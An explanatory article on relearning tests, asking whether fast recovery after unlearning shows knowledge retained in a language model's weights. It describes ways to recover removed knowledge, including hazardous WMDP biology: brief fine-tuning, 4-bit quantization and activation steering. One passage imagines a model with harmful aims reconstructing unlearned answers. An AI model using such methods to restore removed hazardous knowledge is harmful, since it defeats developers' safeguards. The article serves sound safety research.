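# Relearning speed as evidence of retained knowledge after fine-tuning or unlearning

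## What a relearning test measures

A relearning test checks what information a neural network retains after someone has trained it to stop giving certain answers. The tester trains the network a little further and records how fast, or how far, the lost answers come back. Researchers use these tests mostly on large language models, to judge whether a model has really lost dangerous or private information. They disagree about how to interpret the results, because quick recovery may mean that the network kept the information or only that it learns quickly.

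A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers set these weights in a long first phase called pretraining. The model makes predictions throughout an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. The model learns most of its factual knowledge in this phase. Fine-tuning is any further training on a much smaller and more selected body of material. Developers can use it to teach the model a tone, a format, a habit of refusing some requests, or new facts.

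Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose specified knowledge while keeping the rest. The developer prepares a forget set of material the model should lose and a retain set of material it should keep. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) built one forget set from major twentieth-century events and the years they happened, and paired it with a retain set of educational web text. A developer could in principle remove the unwanted material from the pretraining data and retrain from scratch, but Deeb and Roger consider this impractical with current dataset sizes.

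They tested several ways of unlearning. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a text, and gradient ascent simply raises it on the forget set. Gradient difference adds a term that protects the retain set, so that training minimises

loss = −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set),

where α sets the weight of the protection (with α = 0 the method is plain gradient ascent again). Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's internal activity: it disturbs the activations in some layers when the prompt concerns the forbidden subject and preserves them otherwise. Training on wrong answers is the crudest of these methods. The developer takes each multiple-choice question in the forget set, writes out every incorrect option as a plain statement, and trains the model on those statements.

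All of these methods can change what a model answers, but a changed answer is weak evidence about what information remains in the weights. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) gives the example of a network that recognises handwritten digits and is supposed to forget the digit 9. If someone deletes the output for 9, the network labels every image of a 9 as some digit from 0 to 8, but it may still contain everything it held about the shape of a 9. That would be suppression, in which the information is still in the weights but no longer determines the answers. In erasure, the weights no longer contain any information about the answer.

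Deeb and Roger make erasure precise with a counterfactual. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had dated from 1949, and suppose the model had gone through the same training and the same unlearning in that other world. If the unlearning truly removed the fact, the final weights should not be predictably different between the two worlds. Formally, let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after the initial training and U the unlearning process. Erasure is then complete if and only if

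I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition covers only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge, which is why the example sets 1948 against 1949 and not against some absurd date. Nobody can simply read this quantity off a model with billions of weights. Testers need something they can observe that moves with it, and relearning is one candidate.

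### Savings in human memory

Psychologists faced the same difficulty in studying human memory. In *Memory* (1885), the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus considered a person who learns a poem by heart, leaves it alone for half a year, and then cannot recall it however hard they try. A recall test, which can only be passed or failed, would record a failure. Yet relearning the poem takes noticeably fewer repetitions than learning it the first time, and fewer than the same person would now need for a similar poem of the same length. Ebbinghaus concluded that the seemingly forgotten poem "still in a certain sense exists", and he used the effort saved to measure how much of it remained.

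Psychologists call this quantity savings:

savings = (first effort − second effort) / first effort.

If a poem took 20 readings to learn the first time and takes 8 the second time, the savings are 12 of the original 20 readings, or 60%. Savings of zero mean that relearning took as many readings as learning did.

In 1879–80, Ebbinghaus ran 163 double tests with himself as the only subject, most of them using eight lists of 13 nonsense syllables. He learned the lists until he could recite each one twice without a mistake, then relearned them to the same standard after an interval of about 20 minutes to 31 days. Savings, the percentage reduction in learning time after subtracting the time spent on the recitations, were 58% after 19 minutes, 33.7% after a day, and about a fifth after a month. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) repeated the procedure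 with one subject, who spent 70 hours on it, and found similar results.

How good a measure is it? Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, give a short proof in its favour. Assume that memory strength grows in proportion to study time, at a rate ν, so that a first learning of length L produces strength νL. After a delay t a fraction f(t) of that strength remains, and relearning for a time L′ has to make up the difference:

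νL = νL·f(t) + νL′, and therefore (L − L′)/L = f(t).

The left side of the last equation is the savings score. Under the assumption of proportional growth, savings exactly equal the surviving fraction of the memory, however strong the memory was to begin with. Without it, savings of 60% need not indicate twice as much memory as savings of 30%. Murre and Chessa find that the assumption fits Ebbinghaus's data very well, but those data come from one learner and one kind of material.

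Psychologists largely gave up the relearning method, and two of their reasons also apply to machines. First, people get better at learning lists in general, so some of their speed the second time comes from practice rather than memory of that particular list. Ebbinghaus knew this and practised for a long time before he began recording results. Second, scores become unreliable when learners must recite the list perfectly once or twice, though testers can fix this by setting a lower standard, such as 80% correct.

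### From people to networks

Ebbinghaus relearned the same lists he had forgotten. In a neural network that has partly forgotten what it learned, retraining on some items can also bring back others. Hinton and Sejnowski described this effect in 1986, and Hinton and Plaut studied it in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987).

Their network had 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units. They trained it on 100 associations between random strings of ten binary digits until it reproduced them perfectly. They then trained it on 5 new random associations without rehearsing the old ones, which degraded the old ones. Finally, they retrained it on 50 of the original 100. In the early stages, the other 50 improved very nearly as much as the 50 in training. The same happened when they retrained on only 10. Because the associations were random, the retrained items gave no information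 about the others, so the recovered associations must have come from what the weights still stored.

Hinton and Plaut explain the effect by how such a network stores associations. Each association is spread across many connections that it shares with other associations, so retraining on a few items pushes all the weights back towards their old values. They illustrate this geometrically with a network of only two weights, whose state is a point on a plane. For each of two associations, the weights that satisfy it form a line, and the trained network is at the point where the lines cross. Later learning moves the network away from that point in a random direction. A small step straight towards one line will then, more often than not, also bring the network closer to the other.

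They worked out the size of the effect for a simple network without hidden units, whose inputs are all 0 or 1. On average, retraining on one association improves another by a quarter of what direct retraining would achieve. These contributions add up. With 50 of 100 associations in training, the expected early improvement on an unretrained item, relative to a retrained one, is

(50 × 0.25) / (1 + 49 × 0.25) ≈ 0.94.

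The advantage shrinks as retraining goes on. *Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) later named the phenomenon and introduced a fixed protocol, in which the experimenter measures error on one subset of the old associations before and after retraining on the other.

Hinton and Plaut's argument requires the damage to move the weights in a random direction, which they call the crucial property of the starting point. An unlearning method instead moves the weights in a direction set by a loss function, so their result makes it plausible, but does not guarantee, that a language model will recover items it isn't retrained on.

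Researchers began using relearning to measure deliberate forgetting in work on image classifiers. Golatkar and colleagues wanted to remove a chosen part of the training data from a network so thoroughly that nobody could distinguish it, by inspecting the weights, from a network that had never seen that part. Deeb and Roger list them among those who used relearning time as a test. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines the metric as the number of epochs, or full passes through the forgotten data, that the unlearned model needs to regain the original model's accuracy on them. A model that needs fewer epochs has probably retained more. Other researchers have measured relearning time in seconds, which *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) criticises for offering little insight into how the learning proceeds.

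### What takes the place of the first effort

The result of a relearning test on a language model can't go straight into Ebbinghaus's formula, because the first term, the work of original learning, is unknown. Ebbinghaus learned and relearned a list in the same manner, to the same standard, and timed both. A model picks up a fact during pretraining from sentences scattered among an enormous amount of other text, and nobody can say what share of the training went into that fact. A relearning test presents short, concentrated material to a model that can already process language, so its training steps are not the same unit as pretraining steps.

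Suppose that pretraining took a million steps and that an unlearned model regains the lost answers in 40 (all numbers here are illustrative). The formula gives savings of 99.996%. If the model takes 50 steps to learn a fact it has never seen, the formula still gives savings of 99.995%. Almost the whole score therefore reflects general skill, a confound that Ebbinghaus practised to remove.

The remedy is the comparison he made in his remark about the second poem. He compared relearning with his own first attempt, and also with the effort a similar, unfamiliar poem would take him now. For a model, the equivalent is a comparison with a never-exposed reference, which is a model trained in the same way but without the forget set. If the reference needs 50 steps and the unlearned model needs 40, the savings are only 20%. If the reference needs 400 steps, the savings are 90%.

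In work on classifiers, a standard form of this comparison is the Anamnesis Index of Chundawat and colleagues. *CovarNav* (2023) describes it as the number of training steps the unlearned model needs to come within a chosen margin of the original model's accuracy on the forget set, divided by the number needed by a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. The index equals one minus the savings, so the two cases just given score 0.8 and 0.1. Values well below 1 suggest that information remains, while values well above 1 may mean that unlearning altered the network so heavily that it now learns more slowly than a fresh one. Training a second language model from scratch is expensive, and many relearning results don't include this baseline. Deeb and Roger regard its absence as the main problem with relearning time.

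### Relearning data and measures

Relearning tests can differ considerably in the data used to retrain the model. The tester may use the lost items themselves, as with Ebbinghaus's lists. Any working network will eventually learn the answers from such data, so only the speed is informative. The tester may instead train on some items from the forget set and test the model on held-out facts. Deeb and Roger divided each of their sets into five parts of 157 questions, trained on four and tested on the fifth. This works only if the four parts don't help the model guess the answers in the fifth. The tester may also train on unrelated text, which contains none of the lost answers.

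The choice of measure depends partly on the training data. When the data includes the lost items, testers usually count the steps or examples the model needs to reach a threshold. *Machine Unlearning* warns that waiting for the model to regain its exact original accuracy can mislead, so the Anamnesis Index accepts accuracy within a margin of the original. Psychologists dealt with the requirement of perfect recitation in much the same way. Step counts also depend on the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights.

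A model may never reach the threshold on held-out facts, so the natural measure is its accuracy after a fixed amount of training. Deeb and Roger tried several learning rates and kept the one that recovered the most accuracy. They report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on held-out facts after the relearning test divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. With illustrative accuracies of 60% for the unlearned model and 75% for the original, the recovery rate is 80%. A model that guessed blindly on four-option questions would score 25%, which in this example is still a recovery rate of one third.

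A high score on any of these measures has two competing explanations. The answers may return because the earlier training suppressed them without erasing them (latent retention), or because the model quickly learns them anew from the relearning data and its other knowledge (fast reacquisition).

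## The case that fast recovery shows retained knowledge

The case for latent retention starts with unlearned models that, after further training, give lost answers the new training data couldn't have taught them. Since the data didn't supply those answers, they must already have been in the weights. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, describe this as jogging the model's memory. They count a result as relearning, rather than ordinary learning, only if the relearning data alone would be insufficient to answer the test questions.

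Deeb and Roger's definition of erasure makes the argument exact. As before, Y is the correct answer and U(θ) stands for the unlearned weights. Call the relearning data D and the relearning procedure R. No procedure can output more information about Y than its inputs hold, so

I(R(U(θ), D); Y) ≤ I(U(θ); Y) + I(D; Y | U(θ)).

The first term on the right is the information about the answer that remains in the unlearned weights. The second is the information about the answer that the relearning data add once those weights are known. If the second term is zero and the model still answers better than chance after relearning, the first term must be above zero, so the unlearning didn't erase the answer.

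When the relearning data do contain some of the lost material, the argument has to rest on speed. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that lost knowledge returns disproportionately fast. They tested Zephyr-7B, an open model, on WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. Unlearning with RMU had cut the model's accuracy on 1,273 biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five examples from the forget set, too few to contain the answers to that many questions, raised it to 62.4% in the best run.

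### Training on text without the answers

The Harry Potter experiment by Hu and colleagues is hard to explain as new learning. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat until it had memorised an excerpt from one of the novels, then made it unlearn the excerpt. For relearning, they used general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, which another language model had written and which shared no text with the excerpt. They then gave the model the first half of fifteen 80-word passages from the excerpt and compared its continuations with the book using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Relearning raised the score well above that of the unlearned model, especially when the unlearning method was gradient ascent, and some continuations reproduced the book's wording. New learning is a poor explanation for this because general facts about the characters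 don't determine the next forty words of a passage. The sample was small, though, with only fifteen passages from one excerpt.

Hu and colleagues ran a more artificial but better controlled experiment. They had a model memorise lists of common English first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearned the lists until it stopped producing the pair. They then retrained it on lists cut off at "Anthony". After 17 steps of relearning, the model completed the pair in 100% of tests if it had appeared seven times in the original lists, 97% if five times, 23% if three and 0% if one. Since the relearning data never contained "Mark", the difference must come from how strongly the model had first learned the pair.

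The kind of relearning text mattered too. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, while lists of women's names did so in 20% of tests and gibberish in 9%. Both hypotheses predict that more closely related text would work better, because it could help the model either recover retained knowledge or learn the pair again.

Hu and colleagues also removed every sentence containing a chosen keyword from the relearning data and tested whether the model still produced it. The keyword was "Hermione Granger" in one test and the title of a book by an invented author in the other. The model produced the missing keyword more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but less often after more unlearning. For WMDP, they used general text based on public articles as the relearning data and had another language model grade the answers from 1 to 10. The average grade rose from 1.27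 after gradient ascent to 6.2 after relearning. That result is weaker evidence because general text on a subject may help the model answer questions about it, and a grader may give a high grade to a fluent, relevant answer that is wrong.

Łucki and colleagues used even less data. They fine-tuned three versions of Zephyr-7B on ten examples from the retain set, which by design doesn't overlap with the forget set. The first was the RMU model. The second was trained with negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that treats the forget set as examples of what the model should not output. The third had ordinary safety training by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which taught it to prefer a refusal to the correct answer.

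| Training | Accuracy before relearning | After ten retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| DPO (refusal) | 27.9% | 57.0% |

A thousand examples brought all three models back to the original level. The refusal-trained model is a useful comparison because refusal training isn't meant to remove knowledge, and the two unlearned models recovered in much the same way. Łucki and colleagues call the ten examples unrelated, but the retain set includes general biology, so the examples are separate from the test questions but not far from them in subject.

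Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, BLUR, that includes relearning text at three levels of relevance. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, the highest level was text about the character and the middle level was text about wizards and magic. For the RWKU benchmark, where the model had unlearned facts about 200 famous people, the highest level was text about films and celebrities and the middle level was text about car brands. For WMDP, the middle level was college biology. The lowest level was always 20 paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless pseudo-Latin filler. The scores below measure how much of the original model's answer reappears in the new answer, from 0 to 1. SCRUB is a third unlearning method.

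| Forget set | Method | Unlearned | Close text | Middle text | Lorem Ipsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter | NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter | SCRUB | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| WMDP | Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP | NPO | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP | SCRUB | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
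| Famous people | Gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Famous people | NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Famous people | SCRUB | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

The most striking result is that text about car brands more than doubled the NPO model's score on famous people, even though such text can't teach facts about film stars. The Lorem Ipsum results are much less impressive. Hu, Kale and colleagues write that relearning improved the score in every case, but their figures show that Lorem Ipsum lowered all three scores on famous people. Its three largest gains came where unlearning had left the answers most garbled, judging by the low probability the original model assigned to them. When a model goes back to writing ordinary English, its answers will share more words with the original answer whether or not it regains the fact.

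Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, the general requests and replies used to make models helpful, can also bring answers back. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, Klochkov (2025) applied unlearning to a Llama-2 model that had memorised BBC news articles published after the model's release. His method keeps the model close to a slowly moving average of its own earlier versions during unlearning. He then fine-tuned the unlearned model on a public instruction dataset that was unlikely to contain the articles, and its score on questions about them rose from 40.2 to 58.1. The model scored 64.2 before unlearning, and a reference model that had never been exposed to the articles scored 33.1. Unlearning therefore left 23% of the original model's advantage over the reference, and fine-tuning on instruction data raised that to 80%.

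Klochkov concludes that the knowledge had stayed in the weights, but two details complicate his result. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, also rose, from 33.2% to 40.8%, so part of what returned may be the ability to answer questions of any kind. And the instruction data restored little of the model's ability to continue the articles word for word, which rose only from 12.3 to 14.3, compared with 56.3 originally.

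### Recovery without any training

If an answer comes back without any relearning data, the model can't have learned it again. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this happens with quantization, which rounds the weights so that each is stored with fewer bits to save memory. They tested six variants of gradient ascent and NPO on news articles and the Harry Potter novels. With methods that also protect the retain set, the unlearned models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, but showed 83% after rounding to 4 bits.

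Their explanation is simple arithmetic. With N bits, quantization replaces a weight w by

Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1).

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. The step Δ is then 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5 (illustrative numbers), both values round to 0 at 4 bits, which erases the change. At 8 bits they round to about 3.1 and 4.7, so most of the change remains. Unlearning methods keep most weight changes small because they use low learning rates and protect the retain set to avoid damaging the model. Rounding to 4 bits therefore makes the original and unlearned models nearly identical. As this account predicts, 8-bit rounding had little effect.

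Zhang and colleagues also tested a reference model that was fine-tuned only on the retain set and never exposed to the text to be forgotten. In one test on the novels, rounding the weights raised an unlearned model's score for reciting the text from 13.0 to 75.6, while the reference model's score went from 14.3 to 13.6. Rounding doesn't produce the text in a model that never had it, so the unlearned model must have kept it.

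Some methods do better on this test. When Zhang and colleagues used a higher learning rate on selected parts of the network, most of the recovery disappeared, though the model's other abilities sometimes got worse. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery after rounding to 4 or 8 bits. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), memorisation stayed low after 4-bit rounding, but the score on questions about the forgotten news still rose by 9.4 points to 28.8. A model that passes this test may still hold the information, because a large change to the weights survives rounding whether it erases an answer or only blocks it.

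### How a small update could undo unlearning

A few steps of training on text other than the forget set can undo hundreds of steps of unlearning. Those who favour retention explain this by what unlearning methods optimise. The loss typically lowers the probability of each word in the forget set, given the words before it. As Hu and colleagues note, this limits what the model will output without removing the associations between different parts of a text. Protecting the retain set and using a low learning rate also keep the model near its starting point. Unlearning is therefore likely to make a small change that blocks the answer but leaves the earlier computation that finds it in place. Any later training that weakens the block allows the model to give the answer again.

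Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, call such a change a wrapper. If the pretrained model computes f(x), fine-tuning can leave f unchanged and add a simple function g, so that the model outputs g(f(x)). One of their models counted how often a certain letter occurred in a string. They fine-tuned it to count a different letter, using strings in which the new letter always occurred a fixed number of times more than the old one. The model could get every answer right by counting the old letter and adding a constant. They found that fine-tuning rarely alters the original capability much. Removing a few weights or training for a few steps on part of the original data revived it. The models were small and most of the skills were as simple as counting, so the results show how a wrapper can form but not whether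 unlearning a fact in a large model produces one.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for something similar in models that had unlearned facts. They scored each neuron's influence on a correct answer by multiplying its activation h by the gradient of the answer's probability:

influence = h × ∂P(answer)/∂h.

A neuron's influence is positive if it makes the correct answer more likely and negative if it makes that answer less likely. Erasing knowledge should shrink the positive influences, but in the three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, most unlearning methods mainly strengthened the negative ones. The neurons responsible suppress an answer that other neurons still support, and Yang and colleagues call them "spurious unlearning neurons".

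Yang and colleagues added a penalty that stops negative influences from growing during unlearning, then tested relearning on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, with a forget set of 40 questions. On their scale, the original model scored 90, and a wrong answer taken from elsewhere in the set scores about 20. They retrained each unlearned model on a tenth of the forget set and tested it on the rest.

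| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After relearning on a tenth of the forget set | After relearning on general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 19.6 | 87.4 | 26.6 |
| RMU | 14.0 | 88.0 | 20.3 |
| Gradient difference | 19.3 | 45.4 | 21.0 |
| Gradient difference with the penalty | 17.8 | 31.8 | 21.1 |

The penalty reduced recovery after training on the forget-set questions, as the explanation predicts. But training on general instructions restored very little under any of these methods, unlike what Klochkov found for news. So even a model that readily recovers after training on a few related questions may not recover after training on text remote from the forgotten material.

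Yang and colleagues also report large recoveries on multiple-choice questions about celebrities, starting from 0% accuracy. The starting point was 0% because the test used only questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly. Each question had three options, so a model that started guessing at random would score 33%. Guessing could therefore explain the 33% that one model scored after training on general instructions. It is harder to explain the 68% that another model reached after relearning on part of the forget set.

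Newer work examines which layers unlearning changes. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the last ones turn internal representations into words. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught two models the TOFU facts and then had them unlearn the facts about 1% of the authors. They gave each model the same questions before and after unlearning and compared its internal activations using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The activations stayed similar through the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the late ones. This suggests that the model still does most of the processing that leads to the answer before something near the output diverts it.

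Similar activations don't prove that the model is retrieving the same fact, as Xiang and colleagues point out. A second analysis projected the activations onto the two directions in which they varied most. By layer 10, the activations from before and after unlearning were already clearly separate for Chinese questions. The boundary between untouched early layers and altered late ones is therefore less clear than the similarity curves suggest.

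Xiang and colleagues' steering experiment is more direct. They had a copy of the model unlearn a different group of authors and recorded how this shifted its activations. Then they subtracted that shift from the first unlearned model's activations while it answered questions about the authors it had been trained to forget. This recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma2-9B, with no further training and without using the forgotten facts to compute the shift. Random shifts of the same size recovered much less. The percentages are upper estimates, because the researchers tuned the strength of the subtraction on the forget set itself. But a general shift caused by unlearning contains no facts about particular authors, so subtracting it could only have uncovered what the model still held.

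### What the inference needs

Quantization and steering show that information survived unlearning in the models tested. They don't show that every fast recovery has the same cause, and a relearning test, unlike those methods, introduces new data. Fast relearning shows retained knowledge only if the second term of the inequality, I(D; Y | U(θ)), is zero or at least too small to explain the recovery. Checking that the relearning text omits the answers isn't enough, because the model might work them out by combining the text with other things it knows. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) lists this kind of rebuilding from remaining knowledge among the open questions. The obvious check is to test the model on held-out facts that have no logical connection to the relearning data.

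"Fast" also has to mean faster than a reference model that was never exposed to the facts. Neither Łucki and colleagues nor BLUR gave the same relearning data to such a model, and Klochkov's reference model didn't receive the instruction training. Finally, the score has to measure knowledge of the lost fact itself. If unlearning damages a model's ability to write fluently or answer questions, repairing that ability will raise its score on facts it never lost, and perhaps on questions where a fluent guess is enough.

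## The case that fast recovery is cheap reacquisition

A model may relearn an answer quickly without having kept any of it. Capable language models can learn new facts from short texts, and they learn them faster when they already know the subject. A model that has undergone unlearning is still capable and keeps most of its other knowledge, so new learning is a plausible explanation for the return of lost answers.

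The savings formula shows why speed alone can't decide the matter. Murre and Chessa's proof assumes that the learner studies at the same rate, ν, both times. Suppose instead that the rate is ν′ the second time, and let f be the fraction of the memory that survived. Relearning then has to satisfy ν′L′ = νL(1 − f), so

savings = 1 − (ν/ν′)(1 − f).

Savings of 60% could mean either that 60% of the memory survived and learning speed stayed the same, or that nothing survived and the learner is now 2.5 times as fast.

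### Three routes to a quick answer

The simplest way for a model to reacquire knowledge quickly is to train on data that contain the answers. A tester who trains the model on the lost items teaches them again, a problem that Deeb and Roger call "reteaching". This can also happen unintentionally. In WMDP, several questions can depend on the same piece of information, so a tester who trains on some questions may also teach the answers to the held-out ones. Deeb and Roger therefore made a filtered version of WMDP with less overlap.

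The model may also infer the answer from the relearning text. Suppose it has lost the founding year of the World Health Organization, and the text mentions that the organisation turned fifty in 1998. A search of the text for "1948" would find nothing, but the model could get the year by subtracting. Hu and colleagues require only that their relearning data contain no direct information about the test questions.

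*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this happens with TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions based on TOFU and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. The model's accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly. They attribute this to accidental regularities in the set, which let a model guess facts about one author from facts about another. But they wrote ten questions for each author, so if they split the set by question, the same authors would appear in both training and testing. The model may also have become better at multiple-choice questions in general.

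Finally, general skills such as vocabulary and grammar may survive and make any related learning quick. For example, a model that has lost one chess opening but still knows the rules, the notation and the usual purpose of early moves only needs to learn which familiar moves follow which, so a short text is enough. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (Ou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) suggests a possible mechanism. They trained small models on invented biographies and traced the internal connections used to recall them. In the smallest model, these connections formed over about the first 7 of 25 epochs, and later training mostly refined them. An unlearned model that had kept such connections might skip the early phase, though Ou and colleagues didn't test unlearned models.

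General skill differs from the other two routes because it adds no information about the answer. Unlike text that states or implies the answer, a good command of English doesn't make I(D; Y | U(θ)) greater than zero. It may let a model learn a stated date in 10 steps rather than 100 (illustrative numbers), but it can't supply a date that the text neither states nor implies.

### How fast models learn facts they never knew

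Fine-tuning teaches unfamiliar facts rather slowly, so relearning speed can help testers distinguish retained knowledge from new learning. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested Google's PaLM 2-S on questions such as where a person was born. They collected 170 answers to each question, using ten prompts, and counted a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of known and unknown facts. When its accuracy on separate questions peaked, usually after five to ten epochs, it had learned most of the known facts but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 epochs it had learned all the facts in both groups.

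Later work supports this. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on new individuals learned about them slowly and quickly lost accuracy on individuals from pretraining. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, measured the difference fact by fact. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the identifiers of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, they sampled 50 answers from the model for each term. If at least one was right, they counted the identifier as latent knowledge, even if the model's usual answer was wrong.

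Gekhman and colleagues use a similar category, weakly known facts, for which the model's top answer is always wrong but a randomly sampled answer is sometimes right. The table compares such half-known facts with unknown ones.

| Measure | Half-known facts | Unknown facts |
|---|---|---|
| Average epochs to learn a fact in the training data (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi) | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Learned within 20 epochs (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi) | 98.4% | 69.7% |
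| Highest accuracy on held-out facts after training on others (Gekhman and colleagues) | 17.2% | 3.2% |

Each epoch in the medical experiment presented every fact in five wordings, so the model needed about 15 presentations of a half-known identifier and 57 of an unknown one. On average, then, learning speed is some evidence of what knowledge a model already has. It is much weaker evidence about a single fact, because the model also learned some unknown identifiers within a few epochs.

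The results for held-out facts fit poorly with cheap reacquisition. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also trained the model on identifiers for 400 genetics terms and tested it on others. Of the 379 held-out identifiers it had initially got wrong, it got only 22 (5.8%) right at any point in 20 epochs, and most of those had already shown signs of latent knowledge. Among the 338 with no such signs, the gain was negligible. However, identifiers are arbitrary codes, so knowing the subject hardly helps in guessing them.

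Half-known facts also tend to concern well-documented subjects, so it is hard to tell whether the model benefits from traces of the answer or from familiarity with the subject. In the medical experiment, terms with more recorded links to diseases were quicker to learn, even after Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi adjusted for latent knowledge. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that an entity's frequency in pretraining best predicted whether a model would learn updated facts about it. Models learned almost nothing about rare entities, and their gains on common ones soon faded.

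Ou and colleagues separated the two explanations. They assigned made-up birth dates, cities, universities and employers to both real celebrities and invented people. Models learned these facts more easily for the celebrities. They could not have retained any of the answers from pretraining, so familiarity with the person must have helped. This is the best direct evidence for the reacquisition explanation, because a successfully unlearned model would be in much the same position, without the answer but still able to recognise the subject. The largest model tested had only 1.3 billion weights, and larger ones may differ.

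Models that never saw the data do not always learn it more slowly than models that unlearned it. *UNO* (2025) reports that image generators retrained without one class of handwritten digits recovered that class more strongly than generators that had unlearned it, though the reverse was true for photographs of faces.

### The hole left by a clean cut

A reader of Deeb and Roger's work raised a related objection with a thought experiment in which a perfect tool removes everything about Harry Potter from a model and nothing else. The model would still know about boarding schools, folklore and the conventions of children's fantasy. This related knowledge might fit closely around the gap, and a little text about Harry Potter could then be enough for the model to infer much of the rest. Under Deeb and Roger's test, the knowledge would appear to have stayed in the weights even though the tool had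 removed it. The reader suggested filling such gaps with synthetic data.

Roger doubted that this makes the test too strict. He replied that if a little fine-tuning can turn the hole back into knowledge, someone who wants to misuse the model may be able to do the same. A model with harmful aims might also notice the hole and use it to work out the answers. He added that much depends on how the developer makes the hole. If a developer replaced every fact with its opposite, anyone who noticed could swap the answers back.

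The reply is convincing as an argument about safety, because a developer who removes dangerous knowledge wants to prevent the model from regaining it, whether by retrieval or by reconstruction. But the reply doesn't show whether the knowledge was still in the weights, since a model may easily rebuild knowledge that its weights no longer contain.

Deeb and Roger's definition of erasure limits this objection. Suppose there are two worlds in which the novels give Harry's school rival different names. If the gap left by unlearning differs predictably between these worlds, it carries information about the name, so the name wasn't fully erased. If the gap is the same in both, relearning text that gives no clue to the name can't restore it. The objection therefore works only when the relearning text and the surrounding knowledge together determine an answer that neither determines alone, as in the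 anniversary example.

A novel has many more such connections than a list of unrelated dates, because its plot and characters constrain one another. Even so, a model could guess that a school story includes a rival, but hardly that he is called Draco Malfoy. The exact wording that Hu and colleagues recovered would be even harder to infer.

### The same dispute about human movement

Researchers who study human movement have long faced the same ambiguity. In a typical experiment, people steer a cursor while a computer rotates its path relative to their hand movement. They learn to compensate, then practise without the rotation until the compensation disappears. When the rotation returns, they usually adapt faster than the first time.

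Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, explain savings by a retained memory. In their model, adaptation is the sum of two processes:

total adaptation = fast process + slow process.

The fast process learns and forgets quickly, and the slow one does both slowly. Suppose someone adapts, then practises briefly against the opposite disturbance. The slow process may still contribute +10 units while the fast one contributes −10 (illustrative numbers). The two cancel out, so the person looks untrained even though the slow process still holds the old adaptation. To test this, the researchers used a robot arm to hold the hand on a straight path, so that people made no errors to learn from. The original adaptation partly returned. This resembles the recovery of language models after quantization, where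 there is also nothing new to learn from.

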